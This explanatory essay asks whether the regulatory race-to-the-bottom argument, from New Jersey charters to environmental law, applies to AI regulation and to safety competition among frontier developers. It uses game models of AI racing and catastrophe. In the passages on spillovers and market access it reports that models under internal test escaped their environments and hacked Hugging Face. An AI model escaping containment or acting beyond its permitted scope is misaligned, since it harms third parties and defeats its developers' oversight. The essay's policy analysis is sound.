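# How well the race-to-the-bottom analogy transfers from regulatory competition to AI

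## What the race-to-the-bottom argument says and what it needs to be true

In a race to the bottom, rivals each lower a standard in response to the others, until all of them are worse off than if none had. The phrase comes from the study of regulatory competition, in which governments set rules to attract or keep firms, capital or people. For example, a state might weaken its pollution limits to win a factory, or a country might weaken its labor law to keep investors. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now apply the phrase to governments that weaken or hold back AI law because of rivals abroad, and to companies that cut safety work because of competitors. Whether the analogy is sound depends on what the original argument assumes, and lawyers and economists have disputed those assumptions for decades.

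### Company charters

The argument began with company law. For much of the nineteenth century, American states tightly restricted corporations. New York capped a business corporation's authorized capital at $2 million until 1881 and at $5 million until 1890, and corporations generally could not hold stock in one another. New Jersey then began to sell charters with fewer limits. Its law expressly let a company incorporate there and do all of its business elsewhere, so a company could take a New Jersey charter and keep its offices and factories in New York.

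Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court described this history in 1933 as a race "not of diligence, but of laxity." He was writing in partial dissent in *Liggett Co. v. Lee*, a case about a Florida law that charged chain stores higher license fees. New York dropped its ceiling on capital in 1890, after companies had started to leave for New Jersey charters. In 1892 its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modeled on the New Jersey act, on the ground that the company would otherwise incorporate in New Jersey. New York loosened its law again later that year and revised it again in 1901. New Jersey still kept its lead, and the seven largest trusts in 1904 all held New Jersey charters. Brandeis believed that the big industrial states still thought the old limits desirable, but gave them up because companies could get around them by incorporating elsewhere and the states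 did not want to lose the revenue as well.

Delaware copied New Jersey's company law and took over the business of chartering companies after New Jersey tightened its own law under Governor Woodrow Wilson. In a 1974 article, the law professor William Cary attacked Delaware's position, condemned a "race for the bottom" and called for a federal minimum standard. He argued that because managers choose where a company incorporates, states that want charters write rules to please managers at shareholders' expense. Ralph Winter, a law professor who later became a judge, replied that if managers pick a state whose law hurts investors, the share price falls, capital becomes harder to raise and a takeover becomes more likely. In his view, competition between states should therefore push company law toward whatever raises share value.

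Cary and Winter agreed that competition had made the rules looser but disagreed about whether looser rules were worse. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, separated these two questions, since "bottom" can mean "least strict" or "least good" and many quarrels about the phrase come from switching between the two meanings. A race to the bottom in the full sense requires both that standards fall and that the fall leaves everyone worse off.

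### How the race runs

When a rule costs firms money, a firm has a reason to move if it can carry on the same activity under a lighter rule elsewhere and moving costs less than the rule does. Economists call moving for this reason regulatory arbitrage. If a government notices, it relaxes its own rule to attract firms. Its neighbors lose business and tax revenue, so they relax their rules to win them back. In the end, firms may be distributed about as they were at the start, but every government has a weaker rule than it wanted. *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition* (Radaelli, 2004) explains this cycle as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected.

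The usual remedy is a common minimum that no government can undercut. Swire gives the example of child labor in the early twentieth century. Northern industrial states were slow to restrict it because they feared that factories would move to the South, where it was still legal. Congress eventually set a federal minimum, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1941. Much of the damage came from states' delay in passing new laws, which is an example of regulatory chill. Regulatory chill occurs when fear of losing business keeps governments from adopting or strengthening rules, even if they don't weaken existing ones.

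*Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016), a survey of work on labor, the environment, corporate governance and banking, identifies two conditions that a race requires. Firms must move across borders in response to differences in the costs and benefits of regulation, and governments must shape their rules to influence those moves. The survey finds that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances.

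Many things can stop firms from moving. One is the cost of the move. Company charters were an extreme case because moving them cost close to nothing, whereas moving a steel mill is expensive. Firms also have to be able to compare the rules. Radaelli points out that a company learns little from a country's low tax rate if the country also defines taxable income and enforces its tax law differently. Finally, moving frees a firm only from location rules, which apply to what it does in a place. A firm is still bound by the market-access rules of any place where it sells, so a carmaker that wants Californian customers has to meet California's emissions limits wherever its factory is.

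Motive is harder to check. A government may copy a neighbor's lighter rule because it has come to think its old one was foolish. That isn't racing, but it looks the same from outside. The General Electric charter is useful evidence because the governor cited the threat from New Jersey as the reason for approving it. Officials may also relax a rule because they wrongly believe firms will otherwise leave. The public then gets a weaker rule and no extra business.

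Even where firms move and governments try to attract them, whether anyone is worse off depends on who bears the harm that the rule was preventing.

### Why competition might produce good rules

The case for competition goes back to the economist Charles Tiebout, who argued in 1956 that people choose among towns much as shoppers choose among goods. Some towns offer good schools and high taxes, others the reverse, and households move to the towns that suit them. By the same reasoning, a state whose residents care more about wages than about clean air should offer lighter pollution rules, which would benefit both the state and the firms it attracts. According to Radaelli, this requires firms and people to be fully mobile and well informed, with many jurisdictions to choose from. Governments must also be free to write the law they want, and something must stop other governments from copying a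 successful new rule. He thought it hard to find any field of regulation that met all these conditions, even inside an integrated market.

Richard Revesz, a legal scholar, applied the argument to environmental law in the 1990s. He relied mainly on a 1988 model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in which each state sets a tax on capital and a limit on pollution. Lower taxes and looser limits attract capital, which raises wages. Suppose that loosening the limit slightly would raise wages by $50 a head, and that residents would pay $30 a head to avoid the extra pollution. The state should loosen it. If loosening it again would raise wages by $20 and do $40 of harm, the state stops. That is the right choice because the state's own residents earn the wages and breathe the air. Every other state makes the same calculation, and Revesz concluded that the resulting standards are efficient,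 even if they are laxer than before.

Swire accepts that the model's logic is powerful but disputes its assumptions. The model assumes officials know how many plants a weaker limit will attract, how those plants will affect wages and air quality, and how residents weigh wages against clean air, but real officials know none of this precisely. It also assumes that all pollution stays inside the state that permits it, which rules out spillovers, meaning harm to people outside the jurisdiction that gains from the activity. Swire adds that such a calculation also leaves out people not yet born. Finally, the model assumes officials do what residents want. In practice, a few firms facing large compliance bills have far more reason to lobby than millions of people who would each breathe slightly cleaner air.

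He also pointed out that no state in the Oates and Schwab model chooses its rule based on what it expects other states to do. A prisoner's dilemma therefore cannot arise in the model, so the model cannot be used to show that such dilemmas do not occur.

Swire's reply is a strong argument against the claim that competition is efficient as a general matter, but it gives less support for a race to the bottom. As Swire himself says, officials who misjudge costs and benefits can end up too strict as easily as too lax, so ignorance alone doesn't push standards down. Spillovers and lopsided lobbying do push them toward laxity, but his argument doesn't settle the empirical question of how large those effects are.

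### A game with two states

A small example shows how much the argument depends on where the harm falls. Two states want the same plant, which is worth 10 to whichever state hosts it. A strict rule prevents harm of 6. The plant goes to the state with the laxer rule. If the rules are equal, each state has an even chance of getting the plant, so the table gives average results.

| Rules chosen | All harm is local | Half the harm falls on the neighbor |
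|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 5 each | 5 each |
| One lax, one strict | Lax state 4, strict state 0 | Lax state 7, strict state −3 |
| Both lax | 2 each | 2 each |

When the harm is local and both states are strict, each can expect half of 10, or 5. A state that relaxes alone wins the plant but suffers all the harm, which leaves it with 10 minus 6, or 4, so both states stay strict. If both states start out lax, each can expect 2, and one that tightens alone loses the plant and gets 0. They therefore stay lax unless they tighten together.

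If half the harm drifts across the border, a state that relaxes alone gets the plant and only 3 of the harm, for a total of 7. Its strict neighbor gets no plant and the other 3 of the harm, for a total of −3. Relaxing is now the better choice whatever the other state does. It yields 7 instead of 5 if the other stays strict, and 2 instead of −3 if the other relaxes. So both relax and get 2 each, when they could have had 5 each by staying strict. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the traditional account.

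With these numbers, a state gains by relaxing alone once more than a sixth of the harm falls on its neighbor, so the spillover need not be as large as one half. If the strict rule prevented harm of 4 instead of 6, a state that relaxed alone would get 6 even while bearing all the harm, and the two states would race down to 3 each with no spillover at all. A strict rule survives in this game when the host itself would suffer harm worth more than half the plant.

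The game meets the condition that firms move, because the plant goes to the state with the laxer rule. If each state instead had an even chance of getting the plant whatever its rule, a strict rule would be the better choice in both columns, because a lax rule would bring no extra business and would lower the state's average payoff by 3 if the harm is local, or by 1.5 if half of it spills over. The game also meets the condition about governments, since both states choose their rules with the plant in mind.

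### Two uses in AI

Writers on AI sometimes use "race to the bottom" to describe competition between governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors, and that such races are hard to control by regulation beyond a sovereign state's borders. This is close to the original usage, but the fear of losing ground can mean two things. A government might fear that strict rules will drive AI companies abroad, as New York feared losing companies to New Jersey. Or it might fear that its own companies will stay and fall behind foreign ones. The second fear doesn't depend on companies moving, only on a rule slowing them down and the government caring about the lead.

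More often the racers are companies, in particular frontier developers, the few that build the most capable models. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a company that cuts safety testing to release sooner. Its rivals do the same, and all of them end up investing less in safety than they would like, while their competitive positions stay roughly the same. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) makes a similar case and proposes that developers coordinate on safety research. It quotes the charter of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, where the company worried about a competitive race late in AI development that would leave too little time for precautions.

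The game carries over to AI developers with little change. The two states become two companies, the plant becomes a lead in the market, and the strict rule becomes safety testing. If skipping the tests wins the lead, and half the harm from an unsafe product falls on the rival, both companies skip them and end at 2. But the original game assumes that a firm will move to get a lighter rule, while the AI version assumes that less testing makes a company faster and that speed wins customers. These are claims about engineering and markets, so studies of where factories locate can't settle them.

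Published definitions of an AI race to the bottom make this difference easy to miss. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025, section 3.2.2), written with experts nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the European Union and the United Nations, defines the term as a competitive scenario in which actors such as companies or nation states "prioritise rapid AI development over safety." This definition includes neither a firm that moves nor a government that relaxes a rule to attract it, and it at most implies that each rival lowers its standards in response to the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) restores some of this with a definition in which competition drives actors to progressively reduce precautions, standards or oversight, though it still doesn't require anyone to move.

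The broader definition causes problems only when writers use evidence gathered under the old meaning to support the new one. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 states that firms in highly competitive markets with high fixed costs, low marginal costs and strong network effects tend to under-invest in safety. Two of the four works it cites for this are about countries' standards. One is a 1999 article by Porter on trade competition and pollution standards. The other, *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom* (Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, 2022), examines whether governments weaken labor protections when close export competitors weaken theirs. It found no evidence of such a race in two samples that covered most of the world's countries over nearly three decades. Because the study is about governments, it cannot show whether companies neglect safety.

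The same report's example of the early airline industry supports the argument better because it involves companies competing with each other. Carriers on thin margins sometimes skimped on safety procedures to keep fares down. The report also acknowledges that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are lacking, and that a developer may protect its reputation by being careful.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competed against an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on what the opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This is limited evidence that rivals respond to one another, which is the part of the regulatory argument that the version about AI developers most depends on. However, the game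 was designed so that unsafe development offered speed and a chance to catch up, and the results have no bearing on whether a government would weaken a law to keep a company from leaving.

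## Checking whether weaker rules attract AI developers

Writers on regulatory competition list conditions under which rivalry between governments should produce good rules. Smuha (2021) checked AI against five of them in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'*. Governments must be free to set their own rules and able to change them quickly. Firms and officials must be able to compare countries' rules, and firms must be able to switch countries cheaply. One country's rules must not cause large spillovers in others.

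Smuha found that only the first condition clearly held, because no international body could overrule a state on AI. The rules were public, but so complex that people without specialist lawyers could hardly compare them. National governments change course slowly, and the EU needs cooperation among 27 member states. Moving staff, capital and infrastructure would be expensive. As for spillovers, she expected a country with weak rules to suffer most of the harm itself, unless it didn't regard the effects as harmful or built AI systems only for use abroad, such as to hack foreign networks. She called the presence of the conditions "doubtful" and said the evidence needed to settle the matter was lacking.

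These are conditions for a good outcome, so a race to the bottom doesn't always become less likely when one of them fails. If moving is expensive, there is less pressure to race in either direction, but large spillovers make a race to the bottom more likely.

Events since 2021 are relevant to several of the five. Governments have changed course faster than Smuha's account suggests. California's governor vetoed a strict AI bill in September 2024 and signed a milder one a year later. The freedom of American states to set their own rules is now in dispute. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. Spillovers have also become easier to document. *OpenAI asks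 California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two models OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Evidence on the cost of moving still consists mostly of what companies tell governments.

### What a developer could move

A company's legal seat is probably the easiest part of it to move, as it was in the days of New Jersey charters, though Smuha notes that how easy the move is depends on company law in both places. Moving the seat can free a company from its old state's corporate law, but not from that state's rules for selling in its market.

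Staff are harder to move, because a developer that relocated would have to persuade a large part of its workforce to move at once, and immigration rules might keep some of them out. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites a survey in which a third of AI workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs within a year, but these workers change employers one at a time. Abiri also cites a survey by Tech Nation, a British industry group, in which 43% of UK founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Tech Nation linked this to shortages of talent and of capital for growing companies, so the figure is weak evidence on whether lighter AI rules would persuade them to stay.

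A finished data center can't be moved, and OpenAI has estimated that a new five-gigawatt site could cost $100 billion. But a developer doesn't have to be near the computers it uses. According to Abiri, some Chinese firms used cloud services to get around American export controls on advanced chips. A developer could likewise avoid a rule that covers only training done in its home country by renting computers abroad, without moving its staff.

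Model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, are the easiest to move because a copy costs almost nothing. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, other people built many new models from them. Governments can try to stop such transfers. In June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. Controls like these might prevent a developer from taking its best model to a country with lighter rules.

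### Why selling in a strict market removes the reason to move

Much of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, consists of market-access rules. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) describes the duties for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. Providers must document and publish technical information, and those based outside the EU must act through an authorized representative. If a model's training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, its provider must also test it, reduce the risks and track serious incidents. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of annual turnover.

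A developer that moved from San Francisco to Dubai would still have to meet all of these obligations if it sold in Europe. The move would free it only from whatever location rules California had imposed. To the extent that market-access rules are the ones that matter, a government can't attract developers by relaxing its own rules, as in the version of the two-state game where a lax rule attracts no plant.

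That argument requires only that developers want European customers. The "Brussels effect," a term associated with law professor Anu Bradford, is the more ambitious claim that companies apply strict EU standards worldwide when a separate European product would cost too much, and that other governments copy EU law. Apple switched to USB-C chargers globally after the EU required them, and the EU's data protection law influenced later laws in California and Brazil.

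Crum doubts that the AI Act will have the same effect. The Brussels effect depends on products that companies cannot easily divide by market, but Crum argues that AI applications are easy to divide, particularly when the AI is built into a car or a medical device. The Act also leaves many of its standards to be set later, which makes it hard to copy. Crum prefers a theory called experimentalist governance, in which governments facing the same uncertain problem each try their own rules, watch the results and borrow what works.

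If Crum is right, the AI Act will protect people outside Europe less than Bradford expects. The argument about relocation still holds, because any separate version a company builds for Europe must comply with the Act. Crum's theory could also explain some deregulation without a race to the bottom, since a government may loosen a rule after seeing it work badly elsewhere.

Market access can even lead governments to adopt stricter rules. Smuha describes how a company that complies with a strict foreign rule bears a cost that its purely domestic competitors don't. It may then lobby its own government to adopt the rule, so that those competitors bear the cost too.

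### Where market access stops working

A developer can respond to a strict rule by not selling where it applies. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who model AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, point out that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided European launches of their latest AI models, citing legal uncertainty. Google and Meta had earlier left China rather than comply with its censorship laws. When this happens, people under the strict rule lose access to a product, but no factory moves to another country. The pressure to relax the rule then comes from the government's own citizens and businesses, who want the products available elsewhere.

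Downloadable weights cause a different problem. Someone in Europe can download a model from a foreign server and run it at home, and there may be no seller that European law can reach.

A model can also do harm before anyone sells it. OpenAI was still testing the models that hacked Hugging Face, so a rule that takes effect at sale would have come too late. The incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend its law to models in training or evaluation.

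A government can make testing a condition of sale, as the EU does for the largest models. But if a developer uses a model only internally, there is no sale, and the only rules that apply may be those of the place where the developer is located. The developer could then gain by moving, and governments could weaken their rules to attract developers, as in a traditional race to the bottom. This matters more as developers make more use of unreleased models.

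Governments could try to close such gaps by enforcing their laws beyond their borders. In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri and colleagues argue that this forces governments to choose between two risks. If they tolerate differences between their rules, they leave room for regulatory arbitrage. If each government insists on its own rules everywhere it can, companies must build separate products for separate markets and lose the savings of scale. Lancieri and colleagues suggest that groups of like-minded countries may harmonize their rules to avoid both risks, but they expect mostly fragmentation in the near term, with governments guarding their independence over computing infrastructure and training data and cooperating where it benefits them. Fragmentation would weaken the case for a worldwide race to the bottom, but it would also raise companies' costs considerably.

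### Data centers as the new factories

The original race-to-the-bottom argument fits data centers better than any other part of AI. A data center is a physical plant, several governments may want it, and the rules on its taxes, power supply and emissions depend on where it is built.

AI companies remind governments that they can build elsewhere. In 2025, OpenAI told a British consultation that developers choose where to train models based on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance." The same year, Anthropic warned the White House that American developers might have to relocate overseas if the United States didn't meet their energy needs, and that authoritarian governments were already courting them (both quoted in Abiri). Each company was asking for something when it made its statement, so a case where a government won or lost a site over a permit would be stronger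 evidence.

Many American states compete for data centers by exempting their equipment from sales tax. These exemptions cost the states revenue but don't lower any safety or environmental standard. A state that waived its permit limits on generator exhaust to win a data center would come closer to the classic race to the bottom, because it would be lowering a standard and its neighbors might follow. Local harms such as noise would give the state a reason to hold back, but carbon emissions would not, because their harm spreads beyond the state.

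Even a severe race over permits would have only an indirect effect on AI safety. A state could give up its clean-air rules to win a data center without changing any developer's duty to test its models. The location of data centers would affect developers' safety duties if a government imposed those duties on training within its territory, because a developer could then escape them by training elsewhere.

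### Europe's delay

The clearest case of a government easing AI rules is the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the member states gave final approval on June 29. The law postpones duties on "high-risk" AI, which covers uses such as hiring, policing and border control. Standalone high-risk systems have until December 2027 instead of August 2026, and systems built into regulated products have until August 2028 instead of August 2027 (Raposo, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026).

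Some EU rules became stricter. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that, from December 2026, the law bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudifier" tools that make nude images of real people. The law also shortened the grace period for marking AI-generated content from six months to three.

For now, the text of the Omnibus fits a delay better than a retreat, since the high-risk duties remain in the law, though another postponement would change that. Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, also sees only a delay and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real." The Parliament says that the law keeps the Act's main provisions. The Omnibus can still be read as a retreat, because the EU justified it partly by competitiveness. Crum had reported in 2025 that pressure from the US government and complaints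 from European companies and politicians had led the European Commission to consider pausing the Act. People whom a high-risk system harms in 2027 also won't have the protection they would have had under the old timetable.

On either reading, the Omnibus is poor evidence of a race to attract firms. The high-risk duties apply to anyone who sells in Europe, so postponing them helps a company in Texas as much as one in Paris and gives neither a reason to move. The postponement also doesn't change the separate duties on general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier developers.

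### Three American laws

American states are a better test because companies can easily move between them. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York followed with the RAISE Act in December, and Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. All three require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

These states' laws did not get lighter with each new one, as would be expected if the states were racing to attract developers. New York's law sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's, though it lacks California's protections for whistleblowers. Illinois went further than either by requiring independent audits.

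The bills did become weaker on their way to becoming law. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it after heavy industry opposition. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened the law. In New York, the version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) notes that the governor's amendments then brought the act closer to California's.

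CSIS concludes that the strictest proposals failed while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. Legislators may have softened the bills because they feared losing developers, which would be regulatory chill. Ordinary lobbying also explains this outcome, though, and a company can lobby effectively without any prospect of leaving. Three states did add duties where none had existed, despite federal opposition.

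The usual remedy for a race to the bottom is a national minimum, like the one for child labor. The Trump administration instead wants a light national framework that would override stricter state laws, so the pressure to weaken state rules comes from the federal government rather than from competition among states.

### Threats to leave

Developers have sometimes suggested that they might leave a jurisdiction because of its rules. In May 2023 Reuters reported, citing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company might leave the EU if regulations there proved too demanding. The EU adopted the AI Act a year later, with duties for general-purpose models that were not in its original design, and OpenAI stayed.

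In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's conversion from a nonprofit structure. About $19 billion of funding depended on the conversion. OpenAI replied that it had "no plans to leave," according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025). The state later allowed the conversion. Altman had assured California's attorney general that OpenAI would stay and expand, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s pledge to stay in California helped clear path* reports that this was one of the assurances that helped win approval.

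The California episode is the AI case that most resembles the old contests over charters, because officials valued OpenAI's presence and the company used it to bargain. But the dispute was about corporate structure. During it, about three weeks after the first reports, the governor signed SB 53, which OpenAI had opposed. Within a year OpenAI was asking the state to make that law stricter.

Companies can also benefit from differences between jurisdictions without moving. Wu argues in *Techno-Federalism* that technology companies in both the United States and China use these differences to put pressure on regulators. A credible threat to leave may therefore be enough to win weaker rules, but in the two OpenAI cases the governments passed their safety laws anyway.

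### Attracting firms or keeping up with a rival

The two motives can be told apart by asking whether a government would still relax its rule if no company could move. Britain probably would not have delayed its comprehensive AI bill in that case, since Abiri writes that ministers worried overly prescriptive rules might scare off investment. This is traditional regulatory chill, and it is the best example in AI of a government holding back because businesses can move.

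The American and Chinese cases look different because neither government needed to fear that its leading companies would move to the other country. When he announced a 2025 hearing, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. In 2023, China dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules for generative AI but kept security assessments and content controls. Abiri presents the change as part of an effort to keep Chinese developers moving quickly. Lancieri and colleagues suggest that American deregulation may also invite foreign companies to shift operations to the United States, so the motives of outpacing a rival and attracting companies can overlap.

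The remedy depends on why a country relaxes its rules. A common minimum standard can settle a competition for investment. But if the United States relaxes its rules for fear of China, an agreement with Britain and France won't remove that fear.

A separate dispute is whether rules make a country lose its lead. *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argues that they do. ITIF reports that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, equivalent to a year's work by 355 engineers, and that American companies have paid 83% of all fines under EU data protection law. These costs are real, but they come from a competition law and a privacy law, so we can't tell from them what AI safety rules cost. ITIF also says that Chinese companies face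 no comparable burden at home. Abiri disputes this, noting that China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023 and that a security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months.

Abiri argues more broadly that deregulation achieves little because leads in AI don't last. On one public ranking, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. A short lead is less valuable, but even a brief regulatory delay could erase it, which makes officials' fear of delay easier to understand.

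Abiri also argues that good regulation can speed companies up. Firms that completed a British program for testing financial products under supervision received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But stronger firms may have been more likely to enter and finish the program, and helping firms meet a rule isn't evidence that the rule itself cost them nothing. Abiri concedes that bad rules can be costly, and cites American banking reforms that added more than $50 billion a year to banks' expenses.

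Bradford, whose work Abiri draws on, attributes Europe's technology gap with the United States mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labor markets. If she is right, relaxing the AI Act would do little to bring frontier developers to Europe.

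## Checking how few rivals, a large prize and irreversible harm change the race

Unlike a contest between states for a factory, a race between AI developers doesn't depend on anyone relocating. A developer also has only a handful of serious rivals, while an American state has 49. Winning may be worth far more than one factory, and the worst harms could be impossible to undo.

### Trading safety for speed

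*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works safely with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, so *e* measures how much a team minds a rival winning. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

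Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win only by dropping its own safety below *s* − Δ. By going just below that level, it would win and expect a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). Undercutting doesn't pay as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

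The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = min(1, Δ/*e*), which is the result Armstrong and colleagues give.

A lead of 0.2 equals a fifth of what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. With Δ = 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 80%. This can happen even if neither team wants it. If the leader started with safety of 0.5, its rival could win with safety just under 0.3. The leader would then reduce its own safety in response, and the cuts would continue until the rival had no precautions left to drop. If the teams minded losing half as much, the leader could stop at 0.4, and the probability of disaster would be 60%.

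Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. The table shows the results of their formulas for teams with random capabilities between 0 and 1, with *e* = 1.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

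Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, because a team that doesn't know a rival is close behind has less reason to cut its precautions.

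### Whether the leader takes most of the reward

A state that loses a factory can bid for the next one. If AI were winner-take-all, a developer that came second would have no such second chance, so a race would be more likely than in regulatory competition. In commercial terms, the runner-up still gets 1 − *e*, so *e* = 1 in a pure winner-take-all contest.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that AI is not such a contest. They mainly dispute the idea of a race between the United States and China, but much of their argument also applies to companies. They argue that there is no finish line and that knowledge leaks to competitors. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining its methods, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Competitors also train models on a leader's outputs. Anthropic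 reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do this, in more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Customers can switch models easily, and AI products have few of the network effects that keep people on a dominant social network. Arbel and Tokson describe developers changing places on public rankings every month.

They allow one possible exception, an AI that could improve itself and so might turn a short lead into a lasting one, although they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let others catch up. That exception has become more pressing since they wrote. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

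Close competition has two opposite effects on safety in the Armstrong model. It leaves more for the runner-up, which lowers *e*, but it also shrinks the lead, Δ. If *e* falls from 1 to 0.5 and Δ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, safety stays at 0.2. Short leads alone therefore don't show that developers have room to be careful.

Companies can also race for a prize that won't go entirely to one of them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists. Each decides how much of its computing power to devote to capability research. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the main commercial prize, compared with one in three if all are level. Even so, the three devote half their computing power to capability research and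 get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. If arriving early counted for half as much, they would devote only 8% of their computing power to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the value of arriving early so that the developers would race at the assumed speed. The model shows that a moderate advantage for the leader could sustain a fast race, but it doesn't measure how large the advantage is in the real market.

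Gan also finds that the race would disappear if every developer published its capability research immediately, since nobody could get ahead. In the Armstrong model, a close rival makes the leader less safe. The results differ because companies in that model keep everything they gain by cutting corners. Real leaks fall between these two cases, because even a few months' delay before rivals get the research gives developers a reason to race.

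### When a disaster would hurt every developer

In the original argument, a state could accept pollution because much of it drifted elsewhere. An AI catastrophe might destroy the developer that caused it along with its rivals, so each developer has a selfish reason to be careful.

The Armstrong model can include this with one change. The calculation that follows is original and isn't in their paper. Let a disaster cost every team a further *D*, measured in units of the prize, so that a team's payoff from disaster is −*D* instead of 0. If the trailing team undercuts, it expects (*s* − Δ) − *D*(1 − *s* + Δ). If it holds back, it expects *s*(1 − *e*) − *D*(1 − *s*). Setting the two equal gives

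*s* = min(1, Δ(1 + *D*)/*e*).

With Δ = 0.2 and *e* = 1 as before, a loss equal to the prize (*D* = 1) doubles the leader's safety to 0.4. A loss four times the prize (*D* = 4) raises safety to 1, which ends the race to the bottom. Adding the loss has the same effect as dividing *e* by 1 + *D*, because losing to a rival matters less when the alternative is much worse.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar result with a different model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two companies adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable company gets too far ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits. When that danger is low, the companies race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses to let safety research or its rival catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either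 outcome can be an equilibrium, so what the companies expect of each other matters.

The developers in Gan's model also lose everything in a catastrophe, yet they race at a 75% risk. One reason is that each chooses one level of effort for the whole period and can't respond when a rival slows down. The two companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can observe and respond to each other, which seems closer to how real developers behave, although two companies are easier to coordinate than three or more.

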